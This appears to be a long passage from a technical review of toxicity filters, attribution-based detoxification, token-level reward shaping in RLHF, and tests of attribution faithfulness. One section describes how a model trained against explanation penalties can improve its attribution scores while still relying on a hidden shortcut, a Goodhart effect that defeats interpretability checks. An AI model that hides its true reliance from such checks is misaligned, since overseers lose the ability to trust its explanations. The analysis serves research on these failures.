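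Corpus filters can also remove some dialects more than others. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English. They also compared C4 with and without its list of banned words. Their counts imply that the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier had identified as African American English. Some of these removals were justified. The classifier was also unreliable, since human annotators found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents they checked.

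The size of the loss depends heavily on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages from 2024 and counted the mentions of named people that each removed. These are the results for the word list and the three toxicity classifiers:

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
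| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

Women lost more mentions than men under the first three filters, while Perspective API showed almost no gap at its cutoff of 0.8. Part of the gap reflects sexual content, since "pornographic actor" was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women. Because the gap varied by filter, a pipeline's developers can't assume that a bias figure published for one classifier applies to another.

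Language models now do much of the labelling, and their mistakes are harder to trace to particular words. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* that about half of the harmless comments GPT-4o called toxic contained no offensive term. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the comment "Yes you are." Comments without offensive terms were much more common than comments with them, so the error rate on them was still lower.

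Wang and colleagues then prompted three models to describe an imagined author and situation for each short comment. The imagined scenes leaned more towards debate, conspiracy and politics for wrongly flagged comments than for correctly cleared ones. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer errors than the two weaker models but brought in extra topics more strongly. All three slightly avoided racial topics, which could mean that the old bias has weakened or only that training has made the models less likely to mention race. The imagined scenes are not faithful explanations, but adding a topic cue before a comment changed the error rate, so topics seem to have some influence.

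Newer labellers can still flag far too much. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, labelled 1,251,487 news comments and flagged 22.3% of them, including 65.1% of the comments that human labels marked as toxic and 18.8% of the rest. These rates imply that only about 22% of the flagged comments were toxic by the human labels. Even with faithful attribution scores, a pipeline that rewrote every flagged comment would mostly be editing harmless text.

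These studies use different texts and measures from the early ones, so we can't tell from them how much identity and dialect bias has changed since 2018. But they do show that a language model that replaces an old classifier still needs to be checked for these biases.

### Toxicity that no single word carries

A classifier can also be wrong by missing abuse. Hoang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *ToXCL*, distinguish explicit toxic speech, which contains offensive words, from implicit toxic speech, which is coded or indirect. Microaggressions, remarks that demean someone through what they take for granted, are often implicit. An example is:

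"It's nice to meet a woman who can read a map."

Every word in the sentence is harmless. The insult is the unstated assumption that women usually can't read maps. Suppose a good classifier gives the sentence a toxicity of 0.80, and replacing either "woman" with "person" or "read a map" with "speak Finnish" lowers it to 0.05. Scores based on these replacements would be 0.75 for "woman" and 0.75 for "read a map". Both scores are faithful, but they add up to 1.50, although the toxicity can fall by at most 0.80, because the insult depends on the combination. A mask can't show this dependence because it can only list words.

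Masking "woman" might give "It's nice to meet a person who can read a map", which is a reasonable rewrite. But if the data contain many such pairs, the second model may learn that removing "woman" makes sentences less toxic. This is the same error that the biased classifier caused with "gay", and it can happen even when the classifier is accurate and the scores are faithful.

Sarcasm adds another difficulty because it often depends on facts outside the text. "Great job with the library" is praise if the library has just reopened and mockery if it has just burned down. A classifier that sees only the sentence must give the same output in both cases, and any mask derived from it will also be the same, so the result will be wrong in at least one case.

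Bhan and colleagues' results fit this account. CF-Detox changed about 30% of the text in quotes from the microaggressions blog, compared with 14% on DynaHate and 12% on SBF. When no single word makes a text toxic, the search may have to change many words before the label flips. Another possible explanation is that the quotes are shorter, so each changed word is a larger share of the text.

Some models detect such toxicity much better than others. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) tested detectors on posts by fans of otome games (a genre of romance games), where abuse often depends on the community's own vocabulary. OpenAI's moderation service detected 12% of the toxic posts on the Chinese platform Weibo and 6% on Reddit. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, detected 80% and 57%. GPT-4o detected 40% and 10%, while the smaller GPT-4o mini detected 72% and 78%, so a larger model doesn't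 necessarily detect more. Once a model has detected the insult, rewriting the whole sentence is more suitable than masking, because the rewrite can change what the sentence implies.

### The cost of removing toxic text

If masking is so unreliable, a developer might prefer to delete toxic texts altogether, but a model trained without abuse may be worse at recognising it. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a toxicity classifier built on the filtered model's internal vectors had an F1 score of 0.73, which was 0.05 lower than that of the classifier built on the standard model. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study that also found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at classifying toxicity.

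El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*. When they told language models which words in a sentence were toxic, GPT-4.1-mini's combined score for detoxification rose from 0.33 to 0.41. The gain came from staying closer to the original text, while the score for removing toxicity fell from 0.82 to 0.74, so the gain isn't good evidence that the model had trouble recognising toxic words. The experiment also didn't compare models trained with and without toxic text.

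*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It varied the share of training text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, and performance stayed roughly the same across a set of tests that included toxicity detection. But the models scored only 31% to 33% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so they may have been too weak to show a difference.

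Deletion can also reduce bias more than rewriting does. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a small training corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. When a language model rewrote those sentences, the trained model's performance improved slightly, but its bias barely fell. Deleting them reduced bias much more and slightly hurt performance. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance just as much, so the performance loss came from having less text, while the drop in bias came from removing the toxic sentences. The paper suggests that rewriting may have introduced the rewriting model's own biases into the corpus.

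The risk to a model's ability to recognize abuse is smallest when the toxic originals stay in the training data with correct labels. A rewriter trained on pairs of toxic and cleaned text still has abuse in its inputs, while a language model trained only on the cleaned versions loses those examples.

### What can repair the classifier

Better attribution can't close the classifier gap, so the fix has to be a better classifier, different labels or human review, depending on the cause. Dixon and colleagues had an imbalance in their training comments, so they added data. In Sap and colleagues' study of tweets, more data labelled the same way would have repeated the problem, and the annotators needed better information. The choice of annotators matters too. Bhan and colleagues cite evidence that conservative annotators are more likely to label African American English toxic and less likely to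 mark anti-Black comments as harmful. Sarcasm that depends on outside facts needs a reviewer, human or automatic, who can see the surrounding conversation.

Faithful scores are still useful here because they can expose the fault before training. Suppose "gay" appears in 500 texts that the classifier labels toxic and has the highest score in 350 of them. A reviewer can see that the classifier relies heavily on the word and read a sample of the texts to check whether they are abusive. Plausible but unfaithful scores would hide the problem by giving a rude word the highest score instead.

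Such a count works for faults tied to particular words. It would miss a classifier that penalises "She at the library studying" for omitting "is", or one that reacts to political topics in general. Finding those faults requires comparing the classifier's outputs on matched sentences that differ only in dialect or topic.

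## When scores shape the loss or the reward

Some methods leave the text unchanged and use attribution scores to decide how much the model learns from each token. Errors in the scores then make the model learn too much from some tokens and too little from others. Where the scores enter the calculation determines whether these errors only slow training or also change what the model is trained to do.

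### Spreading one reward over many tokens

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. A language model then trains to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually gives one number for the whole response, so a score of 3.1 for a 200-token answer does not show which tokens contributed to it.

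Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide that number among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights. Their method, Attention Based Credit, averages the weights over the heads of the last layer and rescales them to sum to 1 over the response. Token t then receives

rewardₜ = β × aₜ × r, plus (1 − β) × r if t is the last token

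where r is the score of the whole response, aₜ is the token's share of the attention, and β sets how much of the score to spread.

Suppose the response "The film was slow but wonderful" scores 4, β is 1, and the attention weights are 0.5 for "wonderful" and 0.1 for each of the other five words. "Wonderful" receives 2.0 and "slow" receives 0.4, even though "slow" probably lowered the score. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the whole response's. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The dispute over whether attention measures importance at all also applies here.

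They compared their method with leaving the whole reward at the end and with spreading it evenly. The table shows the average reward during training:

| Task | Reward at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Spreading the reward evenly across tokens is a useful control because it uses no information about which tokens matter. On dialogue it achieved 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain, so most of the benefit came from having a reward at every token. On summaries the differences were within the margin of error. The attention weights clearly helped only on the film reviews, where training reached the standard method's best reward in fewer than half the steps. A closer control would shuffle the attention weights among the tokens, which would keep their uneven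 sizes but remove the information about which tokens matter.

In 69% of comparisons, a language model judge preferred dialogue responses from the model trained with attention-based rewards to those from the model trained the standard way. Chan and colleagues did not report the same comparison for a model trained with the reward spread evenly across tokens.

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values instead, which can be negative. The reward model scores partial responses, with blank space replacing the missing parts, and each part's value is the amount it adds to the score on average. For long responses the parts are phrases or whole sentences, because scoring every token is slow. On the summarisation task, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens and 7 with phrases, and the rewards were similar.

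In one example film review, attention put much of the credit on the final full stop and almost none on the earlier words. SCAR could give negative rewards to words in "disturbing to sit through".

SCAR reached a higher reward than the standard method on all three tasks: 9.27 against 6.86 on film reviews, 4.35 against 1.60 on summaries, and 7.31 against 6.93 on instruction following. Reward scores have no natural scale, so comparisons by a separate judge are easier to interpret. Language-model judges rated SCAR's summaries above those from a model trained with attention-based rewards in 60.3% of comparisons, and its answers to instructions in 54.9%. Spreading the reward evenly across tokens scored 6.17 on instruction following, below the standard method, although it had helped in Chan and colleagues' similar dialogue task. Whether rewarding every token helps therefore seems to depend on the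 setup.

SCAR assumes that a reward model trained on complete responses can sensibly score text with parts missing. Deleting text from a toxicity classifier's input causes the same difficulty.

### Letting a search choose the mixture

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, treat SHAP and LIME scores as noisy estimates and search for the best way to combine them. In each trial, they weight the available scores and the original reward, train the language model briefly on 80 examples, and measure the average reward on held-out prompts. They then use a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next weights. After 25 trials, they use the best set of weights for a full training run.

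The table gives the test reward, followed by the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won against the model from before reinforcement learning:

| Source of token rewards | Helpfulness data | UltraFeedback data |
|---|---|---|
| None (reward at the end) | 5.94 / 48.7 | 4.35 / 57.6 |
| Attention | 6.24 / 51.4 | 4.42 / 61.4 |
| SHAP | 5.91 / 54.0 | 4.46 / 53.8 |
| LIME | 5.86 / 54.4 | 4.46 / 59.2 |
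| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 / 56.3 | 4.51 / 64.8 |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, tuned | 5.74 / 51.0 | 4.44 / 59.6 |

The tuned mixture of SHAP and LIME did well on both datasets, but SHAP alone had a lower win rate on UltraFeedback than the standard method. Adding attention to the mixture made the results worse. A thorough search could have avoided this by giving attention a weight of zero, so 25 trials were probably too few, as Koo and colleagues also suspect. The search selects weights for the reward they produce, so a good result does not show that the scores are faithful.

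Koo and colleagues apply a softmax to the scores before distributing the reward, which can reverse the order of faithful scores. The softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. Suppose a response receives a reward of −3 and SHAP correctly gives its three words +1, −1 and −3. The softmax turns these into shares of about 87%, 12% and 2%, so the helpful word receives a reward of −2.6 and the most harmful word receives −0.05.

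### What a fixed total guarantees

Even this reversed split does not change which response is best, because the three token rewards still add up to −3. Let r(y) be the reward model's score for a response y, and let r₁ to r_T be the rewards for its tokens. Suppose that for every response

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = r(y)

If the pieces of a reward add up to the full score, a policy (a way of choosing the next token) receives the same average total whether the reward comes at the end or in pieces. The same policy is therefore best under both schemes. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but that penalty is the same in both cases. Cao and colleagues prove their own guarantee this way, since Shapley values always add up to the full score.

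The argument doesn't require the scores to be faithful, and it would hold even for a random split. Bad scores can make learning slower or noisier, but they don't change the objective.

All three methods meet this condition, with small qualifications. Chan and colleagues also describe a version that adds the spread reward to the original, which doubles the total. Doubling the reward would not change the best policy if reward were all that mattered, but it halves the relative weight of the drift penalty. Their formula with β avoids this. SCAR assumes that a blank response scores zero. If it doesn't, the token rewards are off by the blank response's actual score, which is harmless only if the error is the same for every response to a prompt.

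A more serious gap separates the guarantee from the training algorithm. All three methods train with PPO, a standard algorithm that evaluates each token by the rewards from that token onwards. This normally works because a token can't change rewards already received. But these methods divide the reward after the response is complete, so a later token can change how much credit earlier tokens get.

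Suppose two responses differ only in their last word. Response A scores 1.0 and response B scores 0.8. Attention gives the last word 10% of the credit in A and 50% in B. When the model chooses that word, the reward still to come is 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B, so PPO favours B even though A has the higher total. Leaving part of the reward at the end of the response reduces the problem. In this example, PPO favours A if more than 60% of the reward stays at the end. SCAR's experiments left either 20% or none of it there.

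The original theorem on reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999, rules this out with a stricter condition. It allows extra rewards of the form

F = Φ(text after the token) − Φ(text before the token)

where the potential Φ depends only on the text so far. Over the rest of the response, these rewards add up to Φ(finished text) − Φ(current text). If Φ is zero for every finished text, the sum depends only on the current text, which is the same for every possible next token. The extra rewards therefore can't change which token is best.

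Chan et al. and Koo et al. both cite this theorem, but their potentials contain scores computed from the finished response. Chan et al.'s potential depends only on the current text if that text determines the rest of the response, as when a model always picks its most likely token. During training, the model samples its tokens, so the same beginning can lead to many endings.

The gap caused no visible harm in these experiments. Chan and colleagues found that reward on the film reviews rose steadily as they distributed more of it according to attention. But the results don't support the claim that bad scores can never mislead PPO.

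### Token rewards that change the total

P2T, a method from Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, does not keep the total fixed. It starts with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, such as a line of a mathematical argument. For each token i, it estimates how much the step's score R would change if a padding token took its place:

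Iᵢ ≈ ∇R · (eᵢ − e₀)

Here eᵢ is the token's embedding, e₀ is the padding token's embedding, and ∇R is the gradient of R with respect to eᵢ. One backward pass through the reward model gives the estimate for every token. Because the estimate uses the gradient at a single point, it can, like plain gradients, miss important tokens when the reward model is saturated.

P2T then gives each token the step's full score plus a bonus (or a further penalty if R is negative) in proportion to the size of its influence:

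rewardᵢ = R + 0.5 × R × |Iᵢ| / Σ|Iⱼ|

If a step scores 0.6 and its three tokens have influences of 0.3, −0.5 and 0.2, their rewards are 0.69, 0.75 and 0.66. The token that lowered the step's score gets the largest reward because the formula ignores the sign of the influence. Wu and colleagues tried a version that uses the sign, which is more faithful to the scores, but average accuracy on seven mathematics tests fell from 53.8% to 52.6%. They suggest this happened because positive and negative terms don't balance within a step.

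The rewards for a step of n tokens add up to (n + 0.5) × R. This total grows with the length of the step, so the fixed-total argument does not apply. P2T would change the goal even with perfect attribution, because it adds the process reward model's judgement to a reward for correct final answers.

The formula does limit how much damage a wrong score can do. In a step with a positive score, every token receives between R and 1.5 × R. The results with different stand-ins for a missing token suggest that this limit matters:

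| Token rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48.0% |
| Step score only | 50.6% |
| P2T with the padding token | 53.8% |
| P2T with the average embedding | 52.5% |
| P2T with an all-zero embedding | 51.4% |
| P2T with an end-of-response marker | 50.3% |

Choosing the wrong stand-in lowered the result by up to 3.5 percentage points, more than the 3.2 points that P2T had gained over using the step scores alone. Wu and colleagues blame the meaning of the end-of-response marker, which a reward model associates with a finished answer. The worst choice still did about as well as the step scores alone, so here poor attribution removed the benefit without much further harm.

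The choice of reward model mattered about as much, which parallels the classifier gap. Accuracy was 50.0% with the weakest of three process reward models.

### Weights that multiply the loss

P2T adds its token rewards to the learning signal of GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to the same question and rewards each one. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO normally uses the same advantage for every token in the response.

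Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, multiply it by different weights for different tokens. Their method, FlowTracer, uses attention weights to trace how information could travel from the question through the intermediate tokens to the answer. It first calculates how much of each token's influence can reach the answer:

h(i) = Σ W(i, k) × h(k)

W(i, k) is the attention from a later token k to token i, and h is 1 at a virtual endpoint connected to the answer. Suppose token i has a connection of 0.4 to a dead end, where h is 0, and one of 0.2 to a token where h is 1. Then h(i) is 0.2, and the method sends all of token i's flow along the second connection. It then passes one unit of flow forward from the question and ranks the tokens by how much passes through them. The top 40% get a weight of 1.5 in the loss, and the rest stay at 1.

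This method has no fixed total to protect it, because the weights change how strongly the model learns from each choice. Suppose half of all sampled responses to a question are correct, and at one point in a solution, word A leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and word B 80% of the time. Before division by the standard deviation, their average advantages are 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If only B counts as a high-flow token, its weighted advantage becomes 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. If the model currently chooses both words equally often, the update makes B more likely and A less likely, although A is the better choice.

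Dong and colleagues tested what happens when the extra weight goes to other tokens. These are the averages on five mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B with responses of up to about 1,000 tokens:

| Tokens with extra weight | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.4% |
| Random tokens | 39.6% |
| Top 40% by flow | 43.4% |
| Top 20% by flow | 40.1% |
| Bottom 40% by flow | 37.8% |
| Bottom 20% by flow | 34.0% |

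The random control makes this better evidence than P2T's results. Extra weight alone had almost no effect, so the gain must have come from the choice of tokens. Favouring the bottom 20% lowered results by 5.4 points, while favouring the top 20% raised them by only 0.7. On Countdown, a number puzzle, random weighting did raise accuracy, from 52.6% to 55.0%, but FlowTracer reached 63.2%.

The size of the weight matters too. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the standard method scored 37.1%. A weight of 1.5 on the top tokens raised the score to 39.4%, but weights of 2 and 3 lowered it to 33.3% and 29.7%. Part of that drop may come from larger updates overall, since a weight of 3 on 40% of the tokens raises the average weight to 1.8. Using the raw flow values as weights gave 28.7%, so the values were useful only for ranking the tokens.

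Some of the comparison figures for Qwen3-4B look like a copying error. The results for a method that selects tokens by correlation are identical to the random results on every test with short responses, and to those of a third method with long ones. The Qwen3-8B results in the table don't have this problem.

Dong and colleagues also provide direct evidence that the flow scores are at least partly faithful. When they blocked later tokens from attending to the 20% of tokens with the highest flow, the final answer changed in 45.9% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for the lowest-flow tokens.

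Many of the high-flow tokens were punctuation marks, line breaks and repeated variable names. Giving extra weight only to punctuation and similar separators produced most of the gain, reaching 38.8% accuracy on Qwen3-4B. Weighting these tokens more heavily in the loss improved training, even though they look like implausible choices to a reader and masking commas in a rewriting pipeline would achieve nothing.

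### Penalising tokens in the training data

*IF-GUIDE* trains a model to avoid certain tokens in its training documents. It selects these tokens by their influence scores, which estimate how much training on a token raises the probability of toxic output. Like attribution scores for a classifier's input, influence scores can be high for harmless words.

In a first experiment, removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them lowered it by a third, but perplexity rose by 21%. Many high-scoring documents were full of punctuation and words such as "the", which help to predict toxic and harmless text alike. The corrected score subtracts this shared part:

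score = influence on toxic examples − influence on non-toxic examples

A comma that helps equally with both now scores zero. The method considers only the top 1% of tokens by score, starts with documents that contain many of them, and adds the token on either side of each. It stops after selecting 2% of all training tokens. Some documents that mostly repeat the same tokens still score high for no clear reason.

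The loss then rewards the model for predicting ordinary tokens and penalises it for predicting the selected ones:

loss = −Σ log P(ordinary token) + Σ log P(selected token)

Suppose a harmless word appears 100 times in similar contexts, and the method selects it by mistake twice. Training then raises the word's probability 98 times and lowers it twice, so the model still learns to use it. If the method selects the word in more than half of those contexts, the model learns to avoid it. As with wrong masks, a consistent mistake does far more damage than scattered ones. The penalty also never levels off, because log P keeps falling as the probability approaches zero.

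With the penalty, the share of prompts for which the language model Pythia-1B produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 59.1% to 6.5%. Removing toxic documents with a classifier lowered it only to 35.7%. But the penalty also reduced general performance more. Perplexity rose from 18.7 to 22.2, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.9% to 46.4%, while filtering left perplexity almost unchanged and lowered accuracy to 49.1%. Applying the penalty to models that had already finished their initial training largely avoided this decline, raising perplexity by at most 0.5%.

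The same toxicity classifier chose the toxic examples and scored the results, so the largest reductions were not measured independently. A separate classifier for implicit toxicity measured a smaller drop on the same model, from 56.3% of prompts to 23.0%. It detects subtler abuse, which may also be harder to remove.

### Training a model to produce better-looking scores

The last use puts the explanation itself into the loss. Alongside the usual penalty for wrong predictions, the model gets a penalty when its attribution scores differ from what people marked as relevant:

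loss = prediction error + λ × disagreement with the markings

The hope is that a model with sensible explanations will also rely on sensible evidence. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this with images in which they could control exactly what was relevant. They placed pictures of clothing on unrelated backgrounds and trained a model to identify the clothing. They also planted a shortcut that often gave away the answer: a coloured square in the corner, a matching type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, but only by chance in the main test.

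Their four objectives come from VisFIS, an earlier method that combines them for models that work with images and language:

| Objective | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Images that show only the marked object |
| Uncertainty | Images without the object, on which it should not be confident |
| Invariance | A penalty for attribution scores outside the object |
| Alignment | A penalty for attribution scores that don't match the object's outline |

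The first two change the images, and the other two constrain the scores. Constraining the scores raised agreement with the object's outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Changing the images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with the clearest gains from the sufficiency objective. Neither higher accuracy nor better agreement reliably made the explanations more faithful.

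Scores can improve while the behaviour stays the same, for example when a model is saturated. Suppose the output depends only on the coloured square, through f = min(1, 2 × square). When the square is fully present, f is saturated and its gradient is zero. Dembinsky and colleagues used plain gradients as the training signal, so a penalty on scores outside the object would not penalise the square, even though the prediction would still depend entirely on it.

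This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. Attribution scores may reveal a shortcut if the model wasn't trained to hide it. Once the scores are part of the loss, training can lower the loss by changing the scores while the model keeps using the shortcut. The earlier VisFIS paper similarly found that more plausible explanations can only be expected to improve performance if they are also faithful.

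The accuracy gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the value of λ that did best on the same shortcut-free test they reported. This makes the small gain from constraining the scores even less impressive. There was also little to improve when the shortcut was weak or absent. Cutting the object out of its background removed a corner square completely but left the tint on the object, so sufficiency helped less with the tint. Several objectives also lowered accuracy on images where the shortcut still worked, as one would expect of a model that relies on it less. The benefits of the four objectives did not add up when they were combined.

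The images were synthetic, and the main results come from one fairly small network, though a larger transformer showed the same pattern with less room for improvement. The hate-speech text classifier trained to attend to human-marked words showed a similar split, with better agreement but lower comprehensiveness.

The 4.8-point gain also depended on correct markings, which Dembinsky and colleagues could guarantee because they had placed each object themselves. Real human markings are often incomplete. Attribution scores would be riskier still, because if a model relies on the coloured square as a shortcut, faithful scores mark the square. Training on images cut down to the highest-scoring region would then remove the clothing and keep the square.

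## Testing the scores before they choose training data

A few hundred texts are enough to check whether attribution scores choose better masks than chance would. It is better to do this before training, because afterwards the developer has only a second model that makes strange edits, which could come from the scores, the source classifier or the infilling. The four steps are stating what the scores should explain, comparing their masks with random ones, testing whether the scores find planted words that decide the label, and comparing the masks with words that people marked as toxic.

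### State the question first

Nguyen argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things: the model score they explain, what stays fixed, the output in question, the process that produces it, and the features that can receive a score. This list, which Nguyen calls an attribution contract, is meant for models that generate text, but most entries are simple for a toxicity classifier. For the library sentence, the scores might explain the log-odds of "toxic", with nothing held fixed, and only the nine words could receive a score, not the marker at the start of a BERT-type classifier's input. Such exclusions matter because, in Nguyen's experiment on question answering, the tokens of the chat template, which no user had written, received 36% of the total attribution.

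The rankings also depend on which model score is explained. When Nguyen explained the same output tokens using their logit, log-probability and probability, the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62. For a classifier with a single logit, choosing the logit or the probability doesn't affect how plain gradients rank the words. It can affect how integrated gradients rank them, because the factor relating the two gradients, p(1 − p), changes along the integration path.

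A test has to match the contract by changing only the eligible features and measuring the same model score that the attribution explains. Checking completeness can't replace such a test because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, a method designed to be complete passes trivially. Failing the check is not conclusive either. On a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, Nguyen's integrated gradients missed the true change in output by a median of 47% to 121%, depending on the number of steps. Yet deleting tokens in the order of their scores worked better than deleting them in random order for 91% of the outputs.

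For a rewriting pipeline, the developer should also write down what will happen to the high-scoring words. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to such an intervention and set two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of the intervention before anyone carries it out:

|observed change in output − change predicted by the scores| ≤ ξ

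where ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The second, validity, requires that the model's training covered inputs altered in this way.

The definition of faithfulness should include the intervention, because the same scores can be faithful for one intervention and unfaithful for another. The post with two interchangeable insults is an example. Its toxicity was 0.95 with both insults, 0.94 with one and 0.05 with neither. If the pipeline masks both insults, toxicity drops by 0.90. The Shapley values predict this correctly (0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90), while the deletion scores predict a drop of only 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If the pipeline masks only one insult, toxicity drops by 0.01, as the deletion scores predict, while the Shapley values predict a drop of 0.45.

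Validity is a problem for any classifier trained only on complete comments. A sentence with a mask symbol in the middle is unlike anything in its training data, so its output for that sentence is unreliable. Infilled sentences are closer to the training data, which is one reason to test with the pipeline's own infilling. Madsen and colleagues conclude that scores computed after training can't guarantee either condition, and that developers should build the conditions into the model. They have an interest in that conclusion because they work for a company that has built such a model, but their two conditions are also useful for checking ordinary classifiers.

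### Compare with random masks

A large drop in toxicity after masking proves little on its own, because removing words from a text usually changes a classifier's output. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared raw comprehensiveness scores with a test against random selections in 120 combinations of model, task and measure, with steps of written reasoning as the units. The two methods disagreed about comprehensiveness in 53 cases, and in 49 of those the explanation passed on its raw score but failed the test against random selections. In one case the raw score was 0.95 out of 1, although the flagged steps beat only 19% of the random selections.

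Their main experiments use individual tokens. They cover seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: the sentiment of short and of long film reviews, the topic of news stories, and the logical relation between two sentences. For each text, Basu and Chakraborty kept the top 20% of tokens according to attention weights or gradients, removed the rest, and did the same with 50 random sets of equal size. They measured how much of the prediction survived:

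retention = (s(kept tokens) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text))

Here, s is the model's score for its original answer. In their example, the model gives a film review a 0.78 probability of being positive and gives an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, so retention is 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79. The win rate is the share of random sets that have lower retention.

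Two scoring methods, seven models and four tasks make 56 settings. In 18 of them the average win rate was below 50%, so the high-scoring tokens did worse than random ones. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which often gave the top scores to function words at the start of the sentence. Only two of the 18 win rates were below 40%.

### How many sentences a test needs

For a single text, *ICE* calculates a p-value, the probability of doing this well by chance:

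p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (number of random sets + 1)

If the scored tokens beat 46 of 50 random sets, the other four did at least as well, so p = 5/51 ≈ 0.098, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Beating all 50 gives p = 1/51 ≈ 0.02, the lowest value possible with 50 sets.

Significance is even harder to reach on short texts. A one-word mask can fall in only nine places in the library sentence, so about one random mask in nine matches the scored mask. Even a perfect choice would have a p-value of about (1 + 50/9) / 51 ≈ 0.13. When Basu and Chakraborty tested BERT on short film reviews, LIME's choices were significant for 11.4% of the texts, while the choices made by attention, gradients and integrated gradients were not significant for any.

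The developer therefore has to pool the results across texts. If the scores are no better than chance, the win rate for each text is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. The average over 500 texts should then stay within about 2.6 percentage points of 50% in 95% of tests. By that standard, six of the 18 poor results in *ICE* could be due to chance.

Adding texts narrows the margin more than adding random masks. Testing 500 texts with 50 random masks each takes 500 × 51 = 25,500 classifier runs. The same number of runs covers 4,250 texts with five random masks each, which shrinks the margin to about 1 point. Ties should count as half a win, because short texts, where the random mask often matches the scored one, would otherwise pull the average below 50%.

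### Adapt the test to removal

The main score in *ICE* measures the effect of keeping the flagged tokens and removing the others, but a masking pipeline removes the flagged tokens and keeps the others. In the post with two insults, keeping only "idiot" and the harmless words leaves the toxicity at 0.94, and keeping "idiot" alone might do the same. If so, its retention would be (0.94 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 0.99, an almost perfect score. But masking "idiot" in the pipeline would barely lower the toxicity, from 0.95 to 0.94, because "moron" is still there.

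The adapted test measures the drop after masking and infilling:

drop = f(original) − average of f over several infilled versions

The average is necessary because infilling can produce a good replacement on one try and another insult on the next. Scored and random masks should get the same number of tries and cover the same number of whole words. Counting tokens instead would make the comparison uneven, because a tokenizer may split one unusual insult into four tokens, and masking all four removes only one word.

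Random masks mostly cover words such as "the" and "on", so beating them is easy. A stricter control masks only random nouns, verbs and adjectives. Masking words from a list of common insults is stricter still, and if the scores can't beat that control, the pipeline doesn't need them.

### The replacement changes the verdict

Basu and Chakraborty ran their experiments with two replacement operators. The first deletes the tokens outside the chosen set. The second replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that point to a label. The win rates sometimes changed completely:

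| Model, task and scores | Deletion | Replacement with other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs, gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

The attention weights in the first row look highly faithful when tokens are deleted, but do worse than random tokens when tokens are replaced. In five of 28 comparisons for attention, changing the operator moved the win rate across 55%, the level Basu and Chakraborty require as positive evidence. In a smaller test on GPT-2, replacing tokens with an unknown-word symbol instead of deleting them lowered the win rate for attention from 59.8% to 12.9%.

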